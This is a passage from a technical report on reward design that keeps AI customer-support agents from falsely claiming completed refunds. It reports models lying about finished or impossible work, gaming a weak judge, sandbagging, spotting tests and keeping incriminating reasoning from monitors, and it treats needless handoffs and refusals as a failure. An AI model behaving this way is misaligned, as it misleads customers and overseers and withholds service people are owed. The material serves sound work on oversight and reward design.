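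Customers may return about an unrelated problem, so a repeat contact is a poor basis for a large penalty. Suppose the company treats any return within 48 hours as proof of a false report, and 28.9% of customers whose problems are fixed come back anyway. If the agent earns 1 for a claim that isn't caught and −1 for one that is, a real fix earns an average of 1 − 0.289 × 2, or about 0.42. It would be fairer to check the payment record when a customer returns, and penalize the agent only if the record contradicts its message.

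The delay also makes training harder. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes the same problem in content recommendation, where evidence of satisfaction is sparse and noisy and arrives after days or weeks. By then, further training may have changed the policy that produced the reply. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same ticket to compare, but a real customer receives only one reply.

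A team can avoid this problem by training a model on old tickets to predict which ones will lead to repeat contact, then using its predictions as the reward. Intercom's resolution model and Meta's model of heart reactions serve the same purpose for other signals. The predictor's input should include the payment record as well as the conversation, because a false refund message can be identical to a true one. Even then, the predictor will learn to count customers who gave up as satisfied unless someone checks a sample of tickets with no repeat contact.

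### Asking the customer to confirm

Customer confirmation works better for problems the customer can test before answering, such as lost mobile data, than for a refund that isn't due for ten working days.

The T-Tech test suggests that customers' ratings can also fail to reflect large differences in quality. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's interactions and 9.3% of the new agent's. Yet the average rating was 4.45 for the old bot and 4.38 for the new agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A reward based on those ratings would have done little to steer training toward the more accurate system.

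Only 10.1% of customers gave a rating with the old bot, and 8.8% with the new agent. If only 8.8% of misled customers replied to a confirmation request, *q* could not exceed 0.088, even if all of them reported the problem. If an honest report earned 0.2, the penalty *c* would then have to be above 8.1. Counting silence as "unknown" would at least avoid rewarding it as a confirmation.

Developers often train agents with simulated customers, which always reply but can be just as easy to mislead as real ones. *τ-bench* (2024) describes one that approved a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking its features. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people and found that the real people behaved differently, so an agent may learn habits that work only in simulation.

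*LOGIGEN* (2026), for example, reports that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than one trained with a more varied customer. But the first agent's performance on the tasks got worse while the other's held up, so someone looking only at the training curve would have chosen the wrong agent.

A simulated customer's mistakes can also cause the agent to lose reward for correct work. In *AutoForge* (2025), simulated customers sometimes gave wrong information or took wrong actions, which made the task fail whatever the agent did. Leaving those cases out of training made the reward more stable.

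If a team does use confirmation, the question should be about a fact, such as "Has the £40 reached your account?", and should go out after the refund is due. The system should send it automatically, so that the agent can't choose the wording or the timing.

### Auditing a sample

An audit can be more thorough than an automatic check because it covers fewer tickets. If auditors examine a share *a* of closures and recognise a false one with chance *d*, the detection chance is

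$$q = ad$$

Li and colleagues prove a result that supports using this product in the break-even formula. If GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, the average direction of training depends only on each attempt's chance of an audit and the reward it gets afterwards. Auditing several attempts from the same group together changes only the amount of noise.

#### The cost of false alarms

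Auditors also make mistakes about good work. Let *f* be the chance that a true fix is wrongly flagged and earns −*c* instead of 1. On average, a true fix then pays

$$1 - f(1+c)$$

If *f* is 0.1, a penalty of 3 reduces the value of a true fix to 0.6, and a penalty of 9 reduces it to 0. With the penalty of 9, an agent that earns 0.2 for a handoff would do better by handing over tickets it had already solved.

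False alarms discourage effort well before that point. With the earlier deduction of 0.1 for trying and a reward of 0.2 for an honest report, an agent should attempt a refund if its chance of success is above 0.125. If *f* is 0.1 and *c* is 3, the threshold doubles to 0.25.

When only audited tickets can be flagged, *f* equals *ae*, where *e* is the auditors' chance of wrongly flagging a true fix that they examine. False claims have to pay less than *h*, the reward for an honest report or handoff, and true fixes have to pay more. Both conditions hold when

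$$\frac{1-h}{d} < a(1+c) < \frac{1-h}{e}$$

If *h* is 0.2, *d* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1, *c* has to be between about 2 and 26 when auditors examine 30% of closures. When they examine every closure, *c* has to be below 7. Auditors who are no better than chance have equal values of *d* and *e*, so no penalty works. An auditor who reads only the conversation is roughly in this position, because nothing in it distinguishes a false refund message from a true one.

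#### How large false alarms can be

Stoianov and colleagues compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers. The judge checked for unsupported claims and broken rules, and caught 74% of the answers in which at least one reviewer had marked an error. The published figures imply that it also flagged 107 of the 318 answers that no reviewer had marked, or about 34%. On closer inspection, 40 of those 107 omitted required information, and the other 67 contained unsupported additions that did not harm the customer.

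A judge with these raw rates could still rank two versions of an agent, which is how the researchers used it, but it would be a poor basis for large penalties. If it checked every ticket and *h* was 0.2, the formula above would limit *c* to about 1.4.

The human reviewers also marked some correct answers as wrong. Their software had corrupted currency symbols that customers had seen correctly, and in 70 cases this was the only reason for marking an error. If those marks had been used in a reward, the agent would have lost reward for mentioning money.

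The false-alarm rate can also change as the agent learns. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two automatic detectors of cheating during the training of a coding model. In one setting, over the first 20 steps, the first detector gave a high cheating score to 2.6% of honest successful attempts, and the second to 0.2%. Later in training, the first detector had the lower false-alarm rate. Teams should therefore measure *d* and *e* several times during training.

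#### Many small penalties or a few large ones

Under the break-even formula, a 2% audit rate with a penalty of 50 is nearly equivalent to a 20% rate with a penalty of 5. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this by training models with random audits at rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, using larger penalties at lower rates to keep the average penalty the same. More frequent audits worked somewhat better. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the trained model's win rate in comparisons scored by AI judges by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5).

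One likely reason is that the model is trained on small groups of attempts. With eight attempts per group and a 2% audit rate, about 85% of groups contain no audited attempt, so any false claim in them earns the full reward. At a 20% audit rate, only about 17% of groups contain no audited attempt. Both rates have the same average effect, but the rarer, larger penalties at 2% make training much noisier.

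The same experiments compared random audits with audits of suspicious answers, those on which two automatic scores disagreed. The targeted audits were no more efficient. They were also harder to plan for, because the two scores disagreed more as training went on, raising the share of audited answers from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

Partial audits can help even when the regular grader cannot tell cheating from good work. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model had to replace digits according to rules, and the grader rewarded one kind of cheating as much as correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Auditing accepted answers and correcting the training signal raised the share of correct answers and reduced cheating, even when the audits covered only a quarter of the accepted answers. However, this was a toy task with audits that were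 always right, and a support team cannot expect its own audits to be that accurate.

As in the fundraising and pollution experiments, the audit has to affect the worker's reward, and the auditor must not benefit from a favourable result. Audits suit questions that no program can answer, such as whether the agent explained a disputed bill correctly. A program can check every claimed refund against the payment record, so auditors can spend their time on the rest.

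### Checking each claim in the reply

Claim checking breaks a reply into individual factual claims and looks for evidence for each one. The refund message contains at least two: that a refund is on its way, and that it will arrive within ten working days. The log contradicts the claim that a refund is on its way, although the shop's documents may support the ten-day timeline.

Stoianov and colleagues' agent at T-Tech is the best-documented support agent trained this way. It answers questions about a programme that pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. The researchers started from 4,270 old conversations between customers and human operators. They didn't want the agent to copy the operators' replies directly, because operators had access to records that the agent did not. A model checked 8,680 of the operators' factual claims against the agent's sources and could fully verify only 74.8%.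 Copying the rest would have taught the agent to make claims it couldn't support, so the researchers used only verified claims as training targets.

#### The reward formula

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\ P(0.3 + 0.7G) + B\bigr) \times W_{\text{rules}} \times W_{\text{form}}$$

- *P* is precision, a score for how well the evidence the agent retrieved in this conversation supports its claims.
- *G* is coverage, a score for how much of the operator's verified information the reply includes, normally limited by how well it meets the customer's request.
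- *B* is a bonus of up to 0.2 for reading the relevant parts of the company's knowledge base, and it shrinks if precision is low.
- *W*<sub>rules</sub> falls from 1 towards 0.4 as the reply breaks more, or more serious, support rules.
- *W*<sub>form</sub> reduces the reward for very long or badly formatted attempts.

Leaving aside the bonus and the two penalties, a fully supported reply that covers half the verified information earns 0.65, while a reply that covers all of it with a precision of 0.5 earns 0.5. Precision multiplies the whole score, so the agent can't offset invented facts by adding more true ones from the operator's reply. If the agent honestly declines a request it can't answer, the formula treats coverage as at least 0.5, so the refusal doesn't score like an empty answer.

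The researchers tried simpler rewards first. They tested each trained agent on 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to handle.

| Reward | Text answers flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules | Replies that addressed the customer's need | Replies that were text answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
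| Precision and coverage combined equally | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding precision alone encouraged short, evasive replies. When only coverage was rewarded, replies addressed the request, but most were flagged because adding an unsupported claim did not lower the reward. The reward that weighted both equally was the F1 score, 2*PG*/(*P* + *G*), where *P* is precision and *G* is coverage. It gives 0 to a fully supported reply that covers none of the operator's information.

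The researchers added the bonus because agents trained on the F1 score also nearly stopped searching the knowledge base and answered from memory. Raising the maximum bonus from 0.2 to 0.4 increased the share of flagged answers from 26.7% to 30.7%. The researchers suggest that the larger bonus let weaker answers reach the maximum reward.

The rule penalties came from human reviewers' comments on 674 answers. The researchers turned recurring complaints into 14 automatic checks, but kept only the ten that flagged the agent clearly more often than human operators. This simple filter reduces false alarms, since a check that often flags experienced staff is probably measuring the wrong thing. The flagged answers in the table include those that broke these rules, so some of the final reward's advantage comes from penalising the same faults that the test counts.

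#### Results with real customers

Closure rose from 63.3% to 80.8% in the randomised test described earlier, even though the researchers did not reward it, and repeat contact fell. Human operators also spent 30.4% less time per customer. Reviewers who didn't know which system they were judging found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments from the new agent (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%).

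Random assignment makes it very likely that the new system caused these changes, but the reward was only one part of that system. It also had a language model, a revised knowledge base and one tool that the old scripted bot lacked. An earlier nine-day trial is better evidence about the reward because it included an agent built on the same model, with the same tools, that had learned by imitating GPT-5.5. Reviewers checked 800 conversations from each agent.

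| Result in the nine-day trial | Trained by imitation | Trained with the final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Critical errors | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Answers with unsupported claims | 5.0% | 0.6% |

The trial also tested a reward for writing in the style of human operators. An AI judge preferred that agent's answers in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but the agent closed only 78.6% of conversations. The researchers had calibrated the judge against human preferences, so even a judge that agrees reasonably well with people can favour the less useful agent.

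*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes another support model trained with GRPO. Its reward also includes detectors for unsupported claims and business risks. Neither system shows how well claim checking works when an agent can move money. T-Tech's agent could only look up information, and its tests covered one programme at one company.

#### Adapting the reward to an agent that acts

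Averaging over claims is risky when one of them matters far more than the others. Suppose a reply makes ten claims, and the only false one is that the refund has gone through. With precision of 0.9 and complete coverage, the reply scores 0.9 under the core of T-Tech's formula. An honest reply could score 1, but the formula also penalises clumsy ways of giving bad news. A single fault with a weight of 0.2, which is within the range the researchers used, would lower the honest reply's score to 0.88, below that of the reply with the false claim.

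A reply that falsely claims an action was completed should therefore earn less than an honest failure report, however good the rest of the reply is. Cao and colleagues' scoring has a rule of this kind, since a single fault cancels the success. To avoid treating all faults equally, a support team could apply the rule only to false claims about actions and use smaller penalties for other faults.

The evidence also has to come from the right ticket. *HERALD* (2026) tested rewards for answers with citations by altering the answers before any training. The remaining loophole was to cite a real document that the agent had never retrieved. A single exact check that the cited document was among those the agent retrieved closed this loophole in all three main attacks, while a larger set of penalties still left gaps. For a refund, the equivalent check is that the payment reference in the agent's reply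 appears in a successful refund call on the same ticket.

Even that check relies on the tool's output. If the tool wrongly reports success, only a query to the payment system will show that the agent's claim is false. The grader should then withhold the reward for a completed refund but not penalize the agent for a false claim, because the agent accurately reported what the tool returned.

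## Designing rewards that pay for admitting failure

An agent that honestly reports a failed refund still gets a reward of 0, so checking the work does not by itself give it a reason to admit the failure. If the grader misses one false claim in five, and gives a reward of 1 to those it misses and 0 to those it catches, a false claim gets 0.2 on average.

A designer can reward an agent for honestly reporting failure instead of relying on penalties, but the agent can also earn that reward by giving up on a ticket it could have fixed.

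### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed actions it had not taken or said it had finished tasks when it had not. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggests that a model could learn this because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. The model may learn to trick a grader that makes mistakes, even when its own reasoning shows doubt. OpenAI does not report an experiment that traces o3's behaviour to its graders.

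For the next model, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from settings where earlier models had been especially deceptive.

| Kind of task | What made it infeasible | A support equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | No network or hardware access, or a task far too large | The agent lacks permission to issue refunds |
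| Broken tools | The tool was disabled or returned error codes | The payment service is down |
| Underspecified requests | Something essential was missing, such as an image | The customer mentions a receipt but attaches nothing |

Infeasible tasks are also easy to grade. Any claim to have completed one is false, so the grader can catch false claims without inspecting the work. This brings the detection chance *q* close to 1.

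OpenAI compared the two models on four tests. The first three measure the share of responses classed as deceptive, and the fourth measures the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Questions about a missing image | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

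The coding result held for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. OpenAI also used a model as a monitor to read the written reasoning of other models in conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The flags cover several kinds of deception, some of them minor, so the 2.1% figure includes more than false completion reports.

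The improvement was largest on the tests that most resembled the training. Deception fell by 64% to 90% in the first three tests, which closely match the three kinds of training task. On AbstentionBench, which also includes false premises and badly posed questions, the share of questions that the model wrongly answered fell by only about a sixth, from 0.56 to 0.47. Guo and colleagues' tests are consistent with this pattern, since GPT-5 often gave no warning when its file-reading tool was broken.

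The two models also differ in many ways besides this training. Without a version of GPT-5 that wasn't trained on the infeasible tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement those tasks caused. They probably caused a good part of it, because the gains closely follow the training settings.

### Results from later models

Honesty about impossible work has not improved steadily since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that when the safety lab Apollo Research gave the model an impossible programming task, it lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, so the weakness may be limited to one kind of task, but infeasible-task training is meant to address that kind.

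OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, in ordinary chat, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested this by having Sol rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI compared many behaviours without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance could account for some of the differences. Sol still made false reports during coding work inside the company. In one case, it edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that this had not happened.

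The same system card gives a reason to be careful with figures from monitors that read only a model's reasoning. In tests with unreliable tools or impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning often identified the failure and sometimes included a plan to disclose it. Its final reply could still present unverified work as finished, which such a monitor would miss. Fewer flags could therefore mean that a model is more honest or that its reasoning reveals less.

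This problem is worse with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It received fewer flags than Sol, but OpenAI also found it less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Apollo also tested Astra and found that it often recognised when it was being tested. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

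### Feasible work that the agent cuts short

Unlike OpenAI's infeasible tasks, the file reviews in OverclaimBench contain no obstacle. The three GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested left 219 reviews incomplete and admitted it in only 14. The other 205 (93.6%) were misleading, even though OpenAI had introduced its infeasible-task training a year earlier.

One explanation is that a model trained on infeasible tasks learns to report obstacles, but not to report that it stopped early. When a refund call fails, an error message appears in the record just before the agent replies. An agent that has read 136 of 221 files sees no such message and has to count what it skipped. Stopping early is also harder to grade, because the grader can't assume that every claim of completion is false, as it can with infeasible tasks.

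Smyth and colleagues' counts allow a rough comparison with the nine models from other developers.

| What the report on an incomplete review did | GPT-5.6 models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Did not mention the gap | 45.2% | 20.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 6.4% | 24.9% |

The GPT-5.6 models made false claims slightly less often than the others but failed to mention the gap more than twice as often. We would expect this if training had discouraged false statements without teaching the models to mention a gap without being asked. But Grok-4.6, from a different developer, omitted the gap even more often, so other causes can produce the same pattern.

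The results on impossible tasks also weaken the explanation. If GPT-5.5 lied about impossible work in 29% of Apollo's samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes presented unverified work as finished when its tools failed, the training may not have worked even in the settings it covered. The file reviews could be one case of a more general failure. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without infeasible tasks, then test both copies on blocked tasks and on long feasible ones.

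Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible causes in training, which call for different remedies. If graders rewarded convincing summaries without checking them, the graders need better evidence. If the training tasks were so short that models always did what they reported, the tasks need to be longer.

False reports about feasible work are common enough to need their own training tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims by coding agents and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the work to a different branch from the one the request was waiting on. Another agent converted one form to use a dropdown and reported that all changes were in place,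 although other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Both tasks were feasible, so a training set of only impossible tasks would not have included them.

A support team could create such cases by limiting how much work the agent can do. Suppose a customer asks for refunds on 40 tickets to a cancelled concert, and the agent can make only 25 refund calls. A program can count the successful refunds and compare the total with the agent's report. For a report with the right count, the reward could be

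$$r = \frac{n}{N} + h\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of refunds made, *N* is the number requested and *h* is the reward for an honest failure report. With *h* at 0.4, an accurate report of 25 refunds earns 0.775. A report that claims all 40, or doesn't mention the other 15, would earn less than *h*. Each extra refund adds (1 − *h*)/*N*, or 0.015, so the agent still gains by doing more of the work if a refund call costs less than that.

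### Rewarding a separate confession

Another approach keeps the reward for the main answer unchanged and asks the model for a second report. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2025 and called the second report a confession. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the process in four steps.

1. The model answers the user, and the usual graders score the answer.
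2. A system message asks the model for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and objectives it should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the confession, so an admission cannot lower the reward for the answer.

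OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those.

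#### Why a weak judge can be enough

The confession's judge can make mistakes too, so a model could in principle learn to deceive it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn this reward. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a correct solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the cheating might also fool the judge half the time. But if the model admits to cheating, it can point to the exact lines where it cheated, and honesty earns more reward if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time.

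OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the actual length, and the judge often accepted this. During training, the answers scored higher but became less accurate. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

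Barak and colleagues later compared the model before and after confession training and found little change in cases where it had behaved well. Where it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

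#### Why the customer may still be misled

This method does not discourage the false refund message. If the grader misses the lie and gives the message a reward of 1, the agent keeps that reward and earns another for confessing. Barak and colleagues accept this and describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour after it has happened, but the customer reads only the message, not the confession.

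Taking back the reward after a confession would undermine the method. Suppose a team cancels the message's reward of 1 whenever the agent confesses, and trains on the sum of both rewards. Let *w* be the most a confession can earn, *a* the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and *b* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Confessing now earns *wa* on average and denying earns 1 + *wb*, so confessing pays only if

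$$w > \frac{1}{a-b}$$

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.5, the confession would have to be worth more than 2.5 times the message.

A company can use confessions more safely once the agent is deployed. It could request the confession before sending the message, and pass the ticket to a human if the agent reports that it missed an objective. This protects the customer without changing the agent's reward, as long as the company does not later use those confessions to lower the messages' rewards in training.

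Confessions work less well when the model is confused. OpenAI found that most missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model had not noticed. If the refund tool wrongly reports success, the agent presumably won't confess that the refund failed. OpenAI also calls the work a proof of concept, done with little data and computation.

### Holding on to honesty the model already has

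Many models already admit some failures before reinforcement learning starts, and the danger is that training will wear this habit away. Feng and colleagues, whose repeated training runs ended with very different admission rates, tried to prevent this with reference anchoring. They kept a copy of the starting model and penalised the model in training for drifting away from it, but only on failed attempts:

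$$\text{objective} = \text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift from the starting model on failed attempts}$$

The penalty applies to every word of an answer that is wrong but correctly formatted. Correct answers are not penalized, so the model can still change how it reaches them. The researchers set β to 0.04 before they saw any results.

| Setting | Spread of admission rates without anchoring | With anchoring | Change in share of problems solved |
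|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.189 | 0.089 | About −0.06 |
| Number puzzle, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.281 | 0.090 | +0.069 |
| Shortest-path puzzle, 1.5-billion-parameter model | – | About 30% of the unanchored spread | About −0.08 |

(The spread is the standard deviation between training runs.)

Anchoring made the small models more consistent but not more honest on average. The larger model became more honest. It falsely claimed success in 14% of its failures, down from 27%, and didn't mention the failure in 2%, down from 21%. It also solved more puzzles, but Feng and colleagues caution that this is one model on one task and does not show that anchoring leaves performance intact at larger scales.

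Part of the effect on the small models came from slower learning. At the same success rate, the unanchored models had a spread of 0.139, and the anchored models' spread was still 36% lower.

The loss in performance seems hard to avoid. Feng and colleagues tried anchoring only the last part of each failed attempt, where the admission appears, and found no detectable benefit. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before the admission roughly halved the spread, but reduced performance about as much as anchoring the whole attempt. Timing may also matter, since anchoring clearly helped when it was in place from the start, but its benefit was uncertain when the researchers introduced it halfway through.

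A support team would also need a reliable state check, because the penalty applies only to attempts that the grader recognises as failures. Under a closure reward, a false refund message counts as a success, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. Anchoring also preserves the starting model's behaviour, so if that model already hides half of its failures, the team should first teach it to admit them.

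### Needless handoffs

The main objection to rewarding honest failure reports is that the agent may report failure, or hand tickets over, when it could have fixed the problem. Arora and colleagues' maze networks always chose the safe square once its reward was high enough, even when they could have succeeded.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5 cannot rule out needless handoffs. A model that declined every request would get a perfect score on AbstentionBench's measure and would never claim to have finished an impossible task. A test for needless handoffs has to include tasks that the agent can complete.

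The closest measurements concern agents that ask for permission they do not need. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as a deceptive behaviour, after researchers noticed them in GPT-5.1 Thinking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a test for agents that avoid a task by asking for confirmation when nothing prevents them from doing it. Another test covers promises to keep working or check back later when the agent has no means of doing so. Both tests measure how well a monitor detects the behaviour, not how common it is. A support agent could avoid a difficult refund either way without recording a handoff, so auditors should count these replies as well.

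#### Testing with matched tickets

A team can detect needless handoffs by making two versions of each test ticket, one in which the refund tool works and one in which it returns an error. The customer's messages are identical in both, so the agent has to try the tool to learn which version it has. The team then measures how often the agent hands over the solvable version and how often it falsely claims to have completed the unsolvable one. The team needs both measurements, because an agent could avoid every false claim by handing over every ticket, or avoid every handoff by always claiming success.

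Some handoffs of solvable tickets are reasonable, because the agent tried and failed. The team should therefore compare the agent's handoff rate on these tickets with its rate before it was rewarded for admitting failure, and separately count handoffs made without any attempt. If an agent hands off 25 of 200 solvable tickets, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 8.6% to 17.8%, which is precise enough to notice if the rate later doubles.

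The broken versions should look like real outages, because an agent that recognises a staged failure may be honest only on the test. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned more often about how it would be graded than it did in simulations of ordinary use.

#### One mixed batch

Suppose an agent trains on 100 tickets, of which 60 are easy, 20 are hard and 20 are impossible to fix. It can fix all the easy tickets and half the hard ones, but it can't tell the hard tickets from the impossible ones until it tries them. A confirmed fix earns 1, an honest failure report or handoff earns *h*, and each attempt subtracts 0.1 from the reward. As at the start of this section, the grader misses one false claim in five, so a false claim earns 0.2 on average. The table gives the total reward for four ways of handling the 100 tickets.

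| What the agent does | Fixed | False reports | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.4 | *h* = 0.8 | *h* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every ticket and admits its failures | 70 | 0 | 60 | **72** | 84 | 88.5 |
| Tries every ticket and claims success on all | 70 | 30 | **66** | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Hands over the 40 difficult-looking tickets untried | 60 | 0 | 54 | 70 | **86** | 92 |
| Hands over everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 80 | **95** |

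If admitting failure earns no reward, the agent gets the most reward by lying about its 30 failures. If admitting failure earns 0.4, the agent gets the most by trying every ticket and reporting honestly. At 0.8, it does better by skipping difficult tickets, so ten customers whose problems it could have fixed have to wait for a human. At 0.95, it has no reason to try any ticket.

The useful range follows from the two break-even conditions given earlier. If caught claims earn 0, *s* is the agent's chance of fixing a difficult-looking ticket and *k* is the cost of trying, then

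$$1-q < h < 1-\frac{k}{s}$$

Here *q* is 0.8, *k* is 0.1 and *s* is 10 in 40, or 0.25, so *h* has to lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

Adding more impossible tickets can eliminate this range. With 60 instead of 20, the agent would fix only 10 of 80 hard-looking tickets. The upper limit would fall to 0.2, the same as the lower one, and no value of *h* would work. The team can avoid this by breaking the tools on easy-looking tickets too. If it spread the 60 impossible tickets in proportion, 45 would look easy and 15 would look hard. The agent would then fix 10 of 35 hard-looking tickets, and the upper limit would be 0.65.

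#### Paying more for a real attempt

At *h* = 0.4, trying every ticket and admitting failure scores only 2 points more than handing over the difficult tickets untried, 72 to 70. The team can widen this margin by rewarding a failure report more when it follows a real attempt. If such a report earns 0.5 and an untried handoff earns 0.3, the margin grows to 9 points, 75 to 66. Both rewards are still above the 0.2 that a false claim earns on average.

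Standard GRPO can push an agent towards giving up too early because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the reward for admitting failure, *h*, is fixed at 0.4, and the agent makes eight runs at an impossible ticket. In four runs it tries the tool before admitting failure, and earns 0.3 after a deduction of 0.1 for trying. In the other four it hands the ticket over at once and earns 0.4. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of −1 for trying and +1 for handing over. On a hard ticket that half of the tries fix, the same split gives trying an average advantage of only +0.43. With equal numbers of hard and impossible tickets, training would therefore push the agent towards giving up, even though trying earns more on average. A higher reward for a real attempt reverses the push on the impossible ticket. Leaving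 out the division also solves the problem in this example.

The grader has to verify that the attempt was real, because an agent could send a refund request with a wrong order number just to get an error. It should check that the request had the right order number and amount, and that the payment system was failing at the time. Some tickets should go to a human without any attempt, for example when the customer asks for a human or the agent has no authority to grant the request. These handoffs should earn the higher rate.

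A team could start with *h* just above the lower limit and raise it in small steps, repeating the matched-ticket test each time. The team should stop when the agent begins to hand over more solvable tickets without trying them. On live tickets, nobody knows in advance which ones the agent could have fixed, so the best evidence is what the human did next. If the human issued the refund a minute later with the same tool, the handoff was probably needless, unless the payment service had recovered in the meantime.
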